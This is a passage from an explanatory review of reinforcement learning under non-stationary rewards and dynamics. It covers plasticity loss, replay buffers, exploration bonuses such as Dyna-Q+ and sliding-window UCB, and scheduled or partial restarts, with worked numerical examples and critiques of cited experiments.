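Dohare and colleagues kept the network adaptable with L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, and with continual backpropagation, which resets a very small share of the least-used units to random values. But Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that several remedies for plasticity loss developed in other settings failed with on-policy agents, and that some did worse than no remedy at all. A group of "regenerative" methods helped consistently.

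In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) connect plasticity loss with churn. They found that as a network loses plasticity, its gradients for different inputs become more alike, so an update for one input disturbs the outputs for many others. They added a penalty for changing outputs outside the current batch. In a sequence of ten versions of CartPole, a pole-balancing task, ordinary PPO averaged a score of 62, while an agent that started afresh with each version averaged 300. The penalty raised PPO's score to 160, and pulling the weights back towards their starting values raised it to 266. On 16 video games, the penalty did best overall, with a combined score of 102 against 55 for ordinary PPO and 71 for the agent that started afresh.

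Even if churn helps agents explore, reducing it may not do much harm. PPO depends on churn less than a greedy agent does, because it draws its actions at random from a probability distribution. DoubleDQN also produces far more churn than it needs for exploration. Schaul and colleagues found that it kept most of the benefit when a separate network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, chose the actions.

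The causes of plasticity loss remain disputed. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also attributes it to growing churn, and proposes network layers that combine a learned path with a fixed one. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms. One is that gradients become too weak, which the paper proposes to counter with a method called sample weight decay.

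### Poor learning or poor data?

When an agent fails after a change, its network may have stopped learning, or the agent may have stopped gathering useful data. Dohare and colleagues warned that reinforcement-learning experiments confound the two. Comparing the agent with a fresh one doesn't separate them, because a new policy network chooses actions almost at random, which restores exploration as well as the ability to learn.

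*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) returns to the ant with changing friction to study exploration. For tasks like this, PPO draws each action from a bell curve centred on the policy network's output, whose standard deviation, σ, sets how widely it explores. PPO adjusts σ during training and tends to shrink it. In 100 repeated runs, reward and σ collapsed together, and the remedies that had worked best also kept σ larger.

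The experimenters then trained ordinary PPO without L2 regularization but forced σ to follow the values it had taken in the L2 runs. This alone gave comparable rewards. When they switched off the action noise, the final policies from these two methods performed equally well, while continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues had ranked above L2, scored about 20% lower. On this benchmark, at least, much of the apparent repair of the network could be an effect of σ.

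Besides widening exploration, a larger σ can help keep policy updates stable. When the bell curve is narrow, a small shift of its centre greatly changes the probabilities of the sampled actions. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the learning problem at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradients become about ten times as large and the curvature about a hundred times as large, so a learning rate that was safe before can now badly damage the policy. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* describes the opposite problem, in which gradients weaken, so "loss of plasticity" seems to cover more than one kind of failure.

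In another test, they let σ shrink and reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². PPO no longer collapsed, but its reward stayed slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. The gap may be due to poor exploration or to the tiny learning rate, which slows all learning. This test alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

Resetting σ also helped after an abrupt change. The team trained a simulated robot arm to reach target positions, then locked one of its joints and continued training. When the team reset σ to its starting value of 1, agents solved the altered task within 100 training rounds and did much better than agents that kept their small σ. The advantage carried over to a real arm, where the team tested one trained policy per method on 50 target points. The team knew when the joint locked, so it could reset σ at that moment. An agent would need a change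 detector to do the same.

Exploration still doesn't explain everything. The image-sorting network received all its data and lost its ability to learn anyway. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured this ability directly in agents that learned to control simulated walking robots. At intervals during training, they gave the network artificial targets, made by adding random offsets to its current outputs, and trained it on them for a fixed number of steps. With L as the average squared error on these targets, plasticity is

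$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

Because of the offsets, every test starts with an error of about 0.5. A network that reduces the error to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8, and one that reduces it only to 0.4 has a plasticity of 0.2. Since the experimenters supply the targets, the score does not depend on whether the agent would have found good ones by exploring.

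Plasticity fell most early in training. Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps improved learning on the two harder of three tasks, and its relative advantage grew as the experimenters added more noise to the robot's observations. But in the most difficult noisy settings, the main cause of failure was runaway value estimates, as in the two-state example, not a gradual loss of plasticity. An agent in that condition needs stable targets more than new data. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) tries to both preserve plasticity and guide exploration by using a critic that also estimates its own uncertainty.

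### Changes in the world and changes in the learner

Large prediction errors are an unreliable signal that an agent should explore again, because they can occur when the environment has not changed. In the two-state example, the error reaches 1.008 after three updates, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 1. With a target network, the error shrinks almost to zero and then jumps to 1.44 at the first copy. Changes in the agent's greedy actions are no more reliable, since DoubleDQN changes about 9% of them per update in games with fixed rules. If a network has lost its plasticity, its errors stay large long after a single real change, as though the environment were still changing.

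An alarm must therefore distinguish changes in the world from changes in the learner. Rewards are better evidence than the full prediction error because they contain none of the agent's own estimates. But their average still depends on the policy. If churn moves our agent from A to B, its average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.4 even though neither action's rewards have changed. Comparing each action's recent rewards with its earlier ones avoids this false alarm, but the agent can make that comparison for B only if it keeps taking B.

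## What did deep agents do when their rewards were reversed?

A reward reversal makes the best choice bad and a bad choice good at once. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) uses such reversals to compare DQN and PPO. DQN acts ε-greedily and trains on a replay buffer of past steps, while PPO samples actions from its learned policy and trains only on its latest data.

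The agents moved through Jelly Bean World, an endless grid that the software generates as an agent walks. Each agent sees an 11-by-11 picture of its surroundings and collects items by walking over them. Green and red items occur equally often, and both are easy to reach. At first, green items gave a reward of +1 and red items gave −1.

The experimenters then reversed the rewards' signs, either abruptly or gradually, at intervals of 1,000,000 or 100,000 steps. Each gradual reversal took the whole interval. Every run lasted 2 million steps, so abrupt runs had one reversal, at the midpoint, with the longer interval and 19 with the shorter one. They ran each setting from five random starts.

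DQN failed under all four schedules. PPO handled slow, gradual reversals well and a single abrupt reversal less well. It did worst with frequent abrupt reversals and slightly better with frequent gradual ones.

The agents' settings help to explain this pattern. PPO trained after every 2,048 steps, so it had about 490 rounds of training per million steps but only 49 between fast reversals. Under the slow gradual schedule, an item's reward changed by only 0.004 between rounds. DQN's buffer held a million steps, so after the single abrupt reversal it took 500,000 steps for half of the data to be new. Under the fast schedules, a full buffer covered equal amounts of both reward functions. If the agent had collected each colour at a constant rate, the stored rewards for each would average zero, and the data would give it no reason to prefer either. DQN's ε had also dropped from 1 to 0.05 over the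 first 200,000 steps and stayed there.

PPO succeeded, but its whole run lasted only as long as one phase of the ant experiment by Dohare and colleagues, in which PPO did worse with each new phase.

### What rescued DQN

Steinparz and colleagues tried several fixes, and DQN recovered from the single abrupt reversal when they combined two of them. They shrank the buffer to 100,000 or 5,000 steps, and they reset ε to 1 exactly when the rewards reversed so that the agent would explore again.

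Restarting exploration at the right time and choosing the right buffer size both depend on information that an agent normally lacks. The experimenters knew when to restart exploration because they had scheduled the reversal. The right buffer size depends on how often the environment changes. In related tests with altered images, shrinking the buffer too far reduced DQN's performance.

Another repair, prioritized replay, trains more often on stored steps with large prediction errors. It was expected to favor new steps after a reversal, since these would produce large errors. It sometimes helped DQN while rewards were stable but rarely helped it recover from a reversal. Old data may again be the reason, because once the network starts to predict −1 for a green item, every stored +1 for a green item produces a large error too.

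The team also replaced ε-greedy choice with a softmax rule, which takes each action with a probability proportional to e^{Q(a)}. The agent then acted almost at random because its action values were close together. Similarly, in our two-action example, with estimates of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, a plain softmax agent takes B 45% of the time, so it would discover B's rise to 0.9 within about 11 steps. But before the change it loses 0.09 reward per step, 18 times as much as an agent with ε = 0.05, and after learning both new values it still takes A 43% of the time.

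Soft Q-learning, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, did better than DQN after changes in the images, but not as well as PPO. It received no signal of when the changes happened.

A newer experiment shows more clearly how much of the problem comes from the buffer. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, trained DQN on Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. Halfway through each 174,000-step run, Luo either swapped the actions or moved the reward. ε had reached 0.05 long before the change, and Luo did not raise it again. The table gives the number of runs that reached 80% of the full score at some point after the change, on a scale where random play scores zero.

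| DQN's replay buffer | Actions reversed | Reward moved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| 28,672 steps | 18 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| 100,000 steps, emptied at the change | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

Old data were the main obstacle. When the actions were reversed, removing those data was enough for the agents to recover, even with little exploration. When the reward moved, four runs still failed with an emptied buffer, and only six reached 90% of the full score. Too little exploration is a plausible reason, but Luo did not test other values of ε. Emptying the buffer at the right moment also requires knowing when the change occurs.

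Some separate evidence suggests that exploration matters. In *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?*, Shi (2022) used deep agents to simulate households deciding how much to spend and how much money to hold. When the money supply began to grow faster, the agents took many periods to adjust, and those that explored more adjusted sooner. The economy's dynamics changed, but the reward function stayed the same.

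Luo's results also suggest caution in ranking algorithms, because changing a single setting changed which method seemed to adapt better. The study compared DQN with Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search. After the reward moved, Disco103's average score was 0.48 higher than DQN's when DQN had the large buffer, 0.07 higher when it had the smaller one, and 0.09 lower when its buffer was emptied. Steinparz and colleagues concluded that policy-gradient methods such as PPO suit changing environments better than Q-learning, but their standard DQN had a buffer half as long as the run.

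In *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), Störck, Hartmann and colleagues tested both agents on two more tasks with changing rewards. In one, a simulated spacecraft has two landing pads, and the rewarded pad switches at random times. In the other, the agent picks up one of two boxes, whose rewards flip at fixed times. DQN again failed to adapt, and Störck and colleagues name its ε schedule as a likely cause. PPO had the highest average return of all methods on the discrete-control version of the landing task but failed to learn the box task, so its advantage in Jelly Bean World does not carry over to every task.

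### Adding surprise to the reward

Steinparz and colleagues wanted an agent that explores after a change it had no advance notice of. Their method, Reactive Exploration, rewards the agent for encountering things it failed to predict.

The agent trains two kinds of model alongside its policy. A reward model predicts the reward for an action, and an observation model predicts what the agent will see next, using a compressed description of the image. Another network learns to infer the agent's action from two successive descriptions. This encourages the description to leave out random flicker unrelated to the agent's actions, so that the agent can't earn endless bonuses by watching noise.

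If r is the actual reward, r̂ the predicted reward and e the observation model's error, the agent learns from the combined reward

$$r_{\text{total}} = w_o\,e + w_r\,\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat r - r)^2 + (1 - w_o - w_r)\,r$$

The weights w_o and w_r set how much the two errors count. Suppose w_o is 0 and w_r is 0.3. Before a reversal, the agent predicts green items correctly and each one is worth 0.7. Just after the reversal, a red item brings +1 where the model predicted −1. The squared error is 4, so the bonus is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the item is worth 1.3. A green item now brings −1, but the same bonus raises its total to −0.1. As the reward model learns the new values, the bonuses disappear and the totals settle at 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green.

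Reactive Exploration brought the clearest gains when only the images changed and the rewards stayed the same. Every 500,000 steps, the experimenters either rotated the agent's view by 90 degrees or swapped the colours of the items and the background. Plain PPO managed the rotation fairly well but failed completely when the colours changed. It recovered at once when the old colours returned, so it had not forgotten the original task. PPO with Reactive Exploration did significantly better in both cases, and in a longer run with a single colour swap, it eventually regained its full performance.

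It also did significantly better than plain PPO after abrupt reward reversals, at both intervals. Under gradual reversals, plain PPO already earned close to the best possible reward, which left little room for improvement.

The p-values for these gains are around 10⁻⁸ or less, but they overstate the certainty because the test treated every tenth 1,000-step average after the first change as an independent observation. Averages from the same run are correlated, and most settings had only five runs.

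It is also unclear which part of the bonus helped after reward reversals. Steinparz and colleagues credit the reward model, which tracked the reversed rewards almost perfectly. But for these runs they report only the weight on the observation error, 0.85, and not the weight on the reward error. Three other curiosity methods, which measure novelty in different ways, did about as well. Flipping the rewards' signs does not change what the agent sees, so it does not directly affect the observation error. The bonus may have helped simply by sending the agent to unfamiliar places.

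However, a bonus for choosing actions more randomly improved PPO after the image changes but not after the reward reversals. The researchers attribute this to the agent already knowing how to collect items and only having to learn which ones to collect.

Reactive Exploration also needs tuning. With w_o = 0.5, ordinary rewards were about 15 times as large as the bonuses, and the agent behaved like plain PPO. Values of w_o from 0.85 to 0.95 worked about equally well. The team chose this range after measuring the typical size of the rewards and errors in a preliminary experiment.

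### The bad news came at once

A reward reversal in Jelly Bean World is fairly easy to detect, because an agent that has been collecting green items keeps collecting them and receives −1 instead of +1.

Learning that red items have become good is harder. Suppose a tabular agent with α = 0.1 can collect green, collect red or ignore both, with estimates of 1, −1 and 0. After the reversal, collecting seven green items lowers the green estimate to −0.04. The greedy action is then to ignore both, which brings the zero reward the agent predicts. Collecting seven red items would make red the greedy choice, but a purely greedy agent never collects them.

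Similarly, a version of PPO with a memory often learned to avoid all items under frequent or gradual reversals. Steinparz and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in an agent that adapts too slowly. Ordinary PPO probably escaped this outcome partly because red items lay all around it, so a random step could easily land on one.

None of the four schedules included the harder case, in which the only option that improves is one the agent avoids. Suppose green items stay at +1 while red ones rise from −1 to +2. An agent that walks around red items doesn't observe the change, and a reward model does not help, because the agent gets the bonus for a surprising red item only after collecting one.

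Luo's experiments also suggest that sign reversals are comparatively easy. Disco103 and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, both finished with nearly perfect scores after a sign reversal, but A2C scored only 0.33 when the observations were reversed instead.

### When the agent already knows the alternatives

An agent can recover much faster if it knows in advance which changes are possible. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Active inference* on a 3-by-3 version of Frozen Lake. One of two cells held a frisbee, which scored 100, and the other held a hole, which scored nothing. The experimenters swapped the frisbee and the hole five times over 500 episodes.

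Active inference is a theory of behaviour from neuroscience. An active-inference agent models how hidden facts about the world produce its observations. It favours plans that it expects to lead to observations it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty about those facts.

| Agent | Average score, no swaps | Average score, five swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, ε falling from 1 to 0 | 80.4 | 65.1 |
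| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |

After the first swap, the reinforcement-learning agents did badly for about 40 episodes, while the active-inference agent recovered after one. Its score of 98.9% is almost exactly what we would expect if it failed once per swap and had an even chance of failing in the first episode, which would average 5.5 failures in 500 episodes.

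This agent had a large advantage, though, because its model already contained both arrangements, with the frisbee in one cell and the hole in the other, or the reverse. It could therefore infer where the frisbee was from a single fall into the hole. The Q-learning agent had to unlearn the old route and find the new one by trial and error.

The Bayesian agent also tracked its uncertainty, but it estimated rewards from accumulated counts and did not model swaps separately. Old evidence built up, so the agent needed more episodes to recover after each swap, much like the agent with plain averages in our two-action example. Uncertainty estimates do not help an agent respond to change if it treats old evidence as permanently valid.

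Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that they compared active inference with standard, "naive" reinforcement learning, and that a Bayesian agent with additional design choices might behave similarly. The experiment shows the value of knowing the possible changes more than an advantage of active inference itself. In the two-action example, an agent that knew B could only be worth 0.4 or 0.9 would still have to try B to find out which, but it would need very few tries.

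### Restarting exploration after an alarm

*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, January 2026) automates the restart that Steinparz and colleagues had timed by hand. It presents MORPHIN, a form of tabular Q-learning that compares each episode's total reward with the running average. When the accumulated difference passes a threshold, MORPHIN raises ε back to 1 but keeps its table of values.

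MORPHIN also raises its step size when prediction errors are large. With the published setting, the step size is halfway between its minimum and maximum at an error of 5, and almost at its maximum at 10. This setting suits a task with a reward of 100. In our two-action example, where errors never exceed 1 if each reward equals its average, the step size would barely change.

The main test was a 9-by-9 grid in which the goal moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning, whose ε decayed only once, took 256 episodes to relearn the task after the first move and failed to relearn it within 300 episodes after later moves. MORPHIN took 136, 175 and 168 episodes after the first three moves. It used about 23,300 steps over the whole run, while ordinary Q-learning used about 40,700.

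These results come from 1,000 runs, but the comparison favoured MORPHIN. MORPHIN changed both exploration and the step size, so the test does not show how much each contributed. An agent with a constant ε would have been a stronger baseline, since the one in the small Frozen Lake test relearned its task after every swap. The detector also had a strong signal, because the goal's old location stopped giving reward when the goal moved.

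The detector did less well at a simulated traffic junction, where the agent set the lights for two lanes. When traffic became heavier, the fall in rewards triggered the detector and MORPHIN recovered quickly. Detection also gave it additional signal plans, so exploration may not fully explain the recovery. When traffic later became lighter, the new rewards lay within the range the agent had already seen and did not trigger the detector. Rewards rose anyway because light traffic is easier to manage, but MORPHIN did not resume exploring to check whether a different signal plan would now work better.

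## How can an agent keep exploring without detecting a change?

An agent can assume that rewards may change at any time and keep retrying the actions it has rejected. Its exploration then doesn't depend on detecting a change. Each retry of a worse action gives up some reward, so the main design question is which actions to retry and how often.

The simplest approach is ε-greedy choice with a constant ε. In our two-action example, A's reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. With ε = 0.05, the agent takes B on 2.5% of steps and loses 0.2 each time. While nothing changes, it therefore loses an average of 0.005 per step, or 5,000 over a million steps. But if B rises to 0.9, the agent switches to B after about 200 steps and loses only about 58 in the meantime.

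If changes are rare, ε = 0.05 is too high. With a step size of 0.1, the agent needs five tries of B, which take about 10/ε steps and cost about 3/ε. The standing cost is 0.1ε per step. If B rises once, late in a run of a million steps, the total loss is about

$$100{,}000\,\varepsilon + \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

This is smallest at ε ≈ 0.0055, where each part is about 550. The best ε therefore depends on how often the rewards change, which the agent usually doesn't know. Random choice also doesn't account for when each action was last checked, so the agent is as likely to recheck an action it tried one step ago as one it hasn't tried for 10,000 steps.

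### A bonus that grows with neglect

In 1990, Sutton described Dyna, a family of agents that learn a model of their environment as they act and use it to plan. The standard version, Dyna-Q, updates its Q-table after each real step and records the reward and the next state in its model. It then picks several recorded steps at random and updates the Q-table from each one, as if it were taking that step again.

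Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the rewards in these imagined steps, as the tutorial *Chapter 10 Dyna-Q+* explains. If the model predicts a reward of r for an action that the agent last tried in that state τ steps ago, the update uses

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where κ is a small constant. One argument for the square root is that if a reward drifts by small independent random amounts, the standard deviation of its total drift grows with √τ. If the reward changes abruptly instead, the square root is only a rule of thumb.

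Planning passes values back from state to state, so a bonus on one neglected move also raises the values of the moves that lead to it. The agent can therefore follow a whole route of neglected moves. An ε-greedy agent would have to pick the same moves in a row by chance, which took about a century in the five-move example.

Sutton and Barto's textbook tests this on two small mazes, and a course handout, *Worksheet 9* (2019), shows the results. IntroRL's *Chapter 8 Planning & Learning* describes the blocking maze, where a barrier closes the short route to the goal after 1,000 steps and a longer route opens. Dyna-Q+ finds the new route sooner than Dyna-Q. A separate rerun, *blocking maze planning*, gave the same result with 0, 5 and 50 planning updates per step.

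The blocking maze is the easier test because an agent that walks into the barrier stops collecting rewards. In the shortcut maze, the old route stays open and a shorter one appears after 3,000 steps. In the textbook's experiment, Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, but Dyna-Q never switched to it. More planning doesn't help Dyna-Q here, because its model doesn't contain the shortcut and each planning update strengthens its preference for the old route.

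Dyna-Q+ also did better before the mazes changed, according to an exercise in Harvey Mudd College's *hw8 solution*. This is probably because its extra exploration led it to a good first route sooner. In the shortcut maze, its lead then shrank slightly before the shortcut opened. By then both agents had learned the best available route, and only Dyna-Q+ was still giving up reward to check others.

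Suppose the agent in our two-action example has no model and adds κ√τ to each estimate when it chooses an action. With κ = 0.01, B's total passes A's 0.6 when 0.01√τ exceeds 0.2, which takes about 400 steps. The agent then tries B, loses 0.2 and resets B's τ. On average, it loses 0.2/400 = 0.0005 per step to exploration, a tenth of the loss with ε = 0.05.

Suppose B rises to 0.9 just after one of these checks. The next check comes 400 steps later and raises B's estimate to 0.45. This narrows the gap to 0.15, so the agent checks again after 225 steps. The following waits are about 110, 42 and 8 steps, and the fifth try makes B the greedy action. The switch takes about 785 steps in total, and the agent loses about 235 in reward during it, 177 more than with ε = 0.05. While nothing changes, the agent loses 0.0045 less per step with the bonus than with ε = 0.05, so the bonus loses less reward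 overall if B stays worse for more than about 39,000 steps.

More generally, an agent with this bonus checks an action with a gap of g every (g/κ)² steps, and so loses an average of κ²/g in reward per step. It loses less by checking an action that looks much worse, because it checks that action less often, which is sensible if large changes are rarer than small ones. Halving κ cuts the average loss to a quarter and makes the first wait four times as long.

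The reward lost to checking also grows with the number of actions. If the agent had 100 actions like B, it would check them on a quarter of its steps and lose an average of 0.05 per step. In a large environment, the agent may never return to exactly the same state, so a separate timer for each state and action helps little.

The bonus treats all neglected actions alike, even if some parts of the environment change much more often than others. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski instead derived bonuses from a statistical model of what the agent is uncertain about. They compared their method with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

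### Forgetting old rewards

The bonus in an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule counts old tries as fully as new ones. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two ways to correct this. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last W steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, it takes the action with the largest value of

$$\bar{Q}_W(a) + \sqrt{\frac{\xi \ln W}{n_W(a)}}$$

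where Q̄_W(a) is the action's average reward within the window, n_W(a) is the number of times the agent took it there, and ξ is a constant. If the agent neglects B, its old tries drop out of the window one by one. The count falls, the bonus grows, and eventually the agent tries B again.

Discounted UCB gradually forgets old rewards by multiplying the weight of each one by a factor just below 1 at every step. It then uses each action's total weight in place of its count of tries. With a factor of 0.999, 50 tries of B count as 25 after 693 steps without another try. Discounted UCB needs only two running totals per action, whereas the sliding window requires the agent to store its last W actions and rewards.

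The table shows how the window length affects our example while nothing changes. We set ξ = 1/2, as Garivier and Moulines did in their simulations. To keep the calculation simple, we treat the averages as exact when the agent chooses its actions. The standard error shows how noisy B's average would be if each of its rewards were either 0 or 1.

| Window (steps) | Tries of B in the window | Standard error of B's average | Standing cost per step | Average gap between tries |
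|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 0.12 | 0.034 | 6 steps |
| 1,000 | 51 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 20 steps |
| 10,000 | 94 | 0.05 | 0.0019 | 106 steps |
| 100,000 | 134 | 0.04 | 0.0003 | 750 steps |

With a short window, the agent loses reward because it keeps discarding what it has learned about B and has to learn it again. Its average for B is still unreliable. With a window of 100 steps, the standard error is more than half the true gap between the actions. With a long window, the agent loses less reward and gets more accurate estimates, but it checks B less often.

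When B rises to 0.9, the agent needs only one try to switch. With a window of 1,000 steps, a try that returns 0.9 raises B's average by about 0.01 and lowers its bonus by only about 0.0025, so B's total stays highest and the agent chooses it again. Under the κ√τ rule, however, each try resets B's bonus to zero, and the agent has to wait before trying B again.

The window is slower to respond when A's reward falls. If the reward drops to 0.2, hundreds of old rewards keep A's average high, and the agent takes A about 280 more times before it settles on B. With a step size of 0.1, the agent took A only seven more times. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the window's length.

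Garivier and Moulines prove a bound that captures both sides of the trade-off. If abrupt changes occur c times in T steps, the expected number of times the agent takes a given action while it is not the best is at most

$$C\,\frac{T \ln W}{W} + cW + (\ln W)^2$$

The first term is the loss from repeated checks, which shrinks as the window grows. The second term allows for up to W steps of bad choices after each change. C depends mainly on the smallest gap between that action and the best one, and grows with the inverse square of that gap.

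If the agent knows T and c in advance, a window of

$$W = 2\sqrt{\frac{T \ln T}{c}}$$

balances the two terms. For a million steps, this gives a window of about 7,400 steps for one change and 740 for a hundred. The regret then grows as √(cT ln T), which for a fixed number of changes is close to the √T lower bound discussed earlier. But if changes keep arriving at a constant rate, the best window has a fixed length and the bound grows in proportion to T. The agent never finishes learning, because new changes keep making its knowledge out of date.

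In one 10,000-step simulation, Garivier and Moulines gave the agent three actions with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third action's probability rose to 0.9 at step 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at step 5,000. Ordinary UCB reacted very quickly to the rise because it had tried the third action so few times that it was still uncertain about it. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first action because up to 2,000 rewards from the high period kept the third action's average high.

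The two forgetting methods moved to the best action much faster over the whole run. They also tracked the changes in a second problem, where one action's success probability rose and fell smoothly, while ordinary UCB failed to identify the current best action. In the first problem, however, the experimenters set the window and the discount using the known run length and number of changes.

*Agent57* (2020), a deep agent that plays Atari games, later used a simplified sliding-window UCB rule with some random choices to decide how strongly to explore in each episode. The best setting changes as the agent learns, even though the game stays the same. The paper recommends a window much shorter than the whole run, but the designer must still choose its length.

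### Starting over on a schedule

At fixed intervals, an agent can also discard everything it has learned and run an ordinary algorithm from scratch. Right after a restart, it has no data on any action, so its uncertainty bonuses are large for all of them and it explores widely. The intervals between restarts are called epochs, and their length plays much the same role as the window length.

For abrupt changes, the right epoch length depends on how many changes there are. Under gradual drift the rewards change at every step, so a count of changes says little about how hard the problem is. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, therefore use a variation budget, an idea that comes from work on bandits by Besbes, Gur and Zeevi. It limits the total amount of change. In a bandit where μ_t(a) is the average reward of action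 a at step t, the total variation is

$$M = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a\,\bigl|\mu_{t+1}(a) - \mu_t(a)\bigr|$$

B's rise from 0.4 to 0.9 uses 0.5 of the budget whether it happens at once or in 500 steps of 0.001. A later fall back to 0.4 uses another 0.5.

A rough calculation shows how the budget determines the epoch length E. Suppose an ordinary algorithm has a regret of about √E per epoch. With T/E epochs, learning costs T/√E in total. A change of size m can make the agent's data wrong by about m for the rest of the epoch, which is at most E steps, so all the changes together cost about ME. Ignoring constant factors, the total is

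$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{E}} + M E$$

which is smallest when E is about (T/M)^{2/3}. The regret is then about M^{1/3}T^{2/3}. With a million steps and a budget of 0.5, an epoch lasts about 15,900 steps, so the agent restarts about 60 times.

That is a lot of restarts when B rises only once. But the same budget also allows 100 changes of 0.005, spread over the run and each too small to measure quickly. The schedule has to cover that case too, so the agent restarts just as often even if those small changes never happen.

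Zhou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat a regret rate of M^{1/3}T^{2/3} in the worst case. If the total variation M grows in proportion to T, so does the worst-case regret for any algorithm. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB-Restart, achieves this rate in T and M when the variation within each epoch is known. If only the total is known, its guarantee weakens to M^{1/4}T^{3/4}. For a million steps and M = 1, this raises the regret bound from 10,000 to about 32,000, ignoring other factors.

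Problems with several steps are more sensitive to change, because an error in one state's value spreads to the states before it. Without restarts, the regret bound for LSVI-UCB-Restart becomes proportional to the number of steps, T, once the total variation reaches about 1/√T, or 0.001 for a million steps. The guarantee is useless at that point, but the agent may do better than the bound because it is only an upper limit on regret.

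In their experiment, the environment switched every 100 episodes between five versions of a problem with 15 states and seven actions. A run had 2,000 episodes of ten steps each. Every version had one chain of correct actions with a very large reward at the end and none along the way. Wrong actions gave small rewards that drew the agent off the chain. In a second set of runs, the environment changed gradually from one version to the next over 100 episodes.

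LSVI-UCB-Restart collected far more reward, on average over ten trials, than the same algorithm without restarts, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05, and a random agent. Its advantage was larger under abrupt changes. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UCB agents rarely retrying an action once they have enough data.

LSVI-UCB-Restart had the advantage of being given the total variation in advance, which a deployed agent would rarely have. A second version used a bandit algorithm to learn which epoch lengths produced the most reward. It also beat the three methods without restarts overall, but its results varied much more between trials. Under gradual change, the methods without restarts did better than this version at first, before the environment had changed much. None of the comparison methods used a sliding window, so the experiment is better evidence for forgetting old data than for restarts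 in particular.

### Restarts that keep some knowledge

A full restart also discards knowledge that is still correct. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce this waste in RestartQ-UCB, an earlier form of Q-learning with scheduled restarts. At each restart, RestartQ-UCB sets every action value to the highest value theoretically possible. The agent then tries each action until experience lowers that action's value.

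A partial restart raises each learned value only as far as the variation budget requires. Suppose an episode has five steps with rewards of up to 1, and the agent has learned a value of 0.5 for an action at the first step. A full restart raises that value to 5. If transitions are fixed and the reward budget is 0.3, the action's true value can't have risen by more than 0.3, so a partial restart raises the learned value only to 0.8. The agent still has a reason to check the action, but needs far fewer tries to rule it out again.

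Nonaka and colleagues also replaced the fixed schedule with adaptive restarts. The agent restarts if, in the time it has left, it would gain more by returning to its best past reward than it would lose by relearning. In a third method, selective restarts, the agent changes only the values of actions that led to a surprising result.

They tested these methods on randomly generated problems and on a "combination lock", where the agent must find a particular sequence of actions to earn the main reward. Adaptive and partial restarts together reduced dynamic regret by 74% on the random problems and by 45% on a lock that changed abruptly every 1,001 episodes. Selective restarts reduced it by 91% on the same lock, but part of that reduction came from the agent's different and faster learning algorithm. Each result comes from five trials.

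RestartQ-UCB did poorly mainly because it restarted very often, usually when its current policy was still earning the maximum reward. The team had tuned it in its favour, and it worked best with its uncertainty bonuses set to zero, which breaks the proof of its regret bound. Without the bonuses, it explored only because each restart reset the values in its table to high ones.

The new methods also have weaknesses. Partial restarts need the variation budget, which is usually unknown, and a cautious guess makes them behave much like full restarts. Selective restarts began to lose reward after several thousand episodes. Adaptive restarts do not respond when the agent's own reward stays the same, so they would miss B's rise to 0.9. A fixed schedule would catch the rise because it forces the agent to try B again even when nothing seems wrong. Nonaka and colleagues suggest combining adaptive restarts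 with widely spaced scheduled ones.

### Some information expires too soon

Checking B is worthwhile only if the agent has time to use what it learns. In our example the rise to 0.9 is permanent, so a delay of 785 steps matters little in a long run. But if B's rises last only 200 steps each, the κ√τ agent misses about half of them because it checks B every 400 steps. When it catches one, its estimate of B goes up to 0.45 and it waits another 225 steps before trying B again, by which time the rise is over. The agent therefore loses reward on its checks indefinitely and never switches to B.

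Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, argue that agents should consider information durability when they explore, meaning how much a reward observed now helps the agent predict later rewards. Windows, discounts and restarts improve the agent's estimates of current rewards, but the agent then explores as it would in a fixed problem, without considering how long the information will last.

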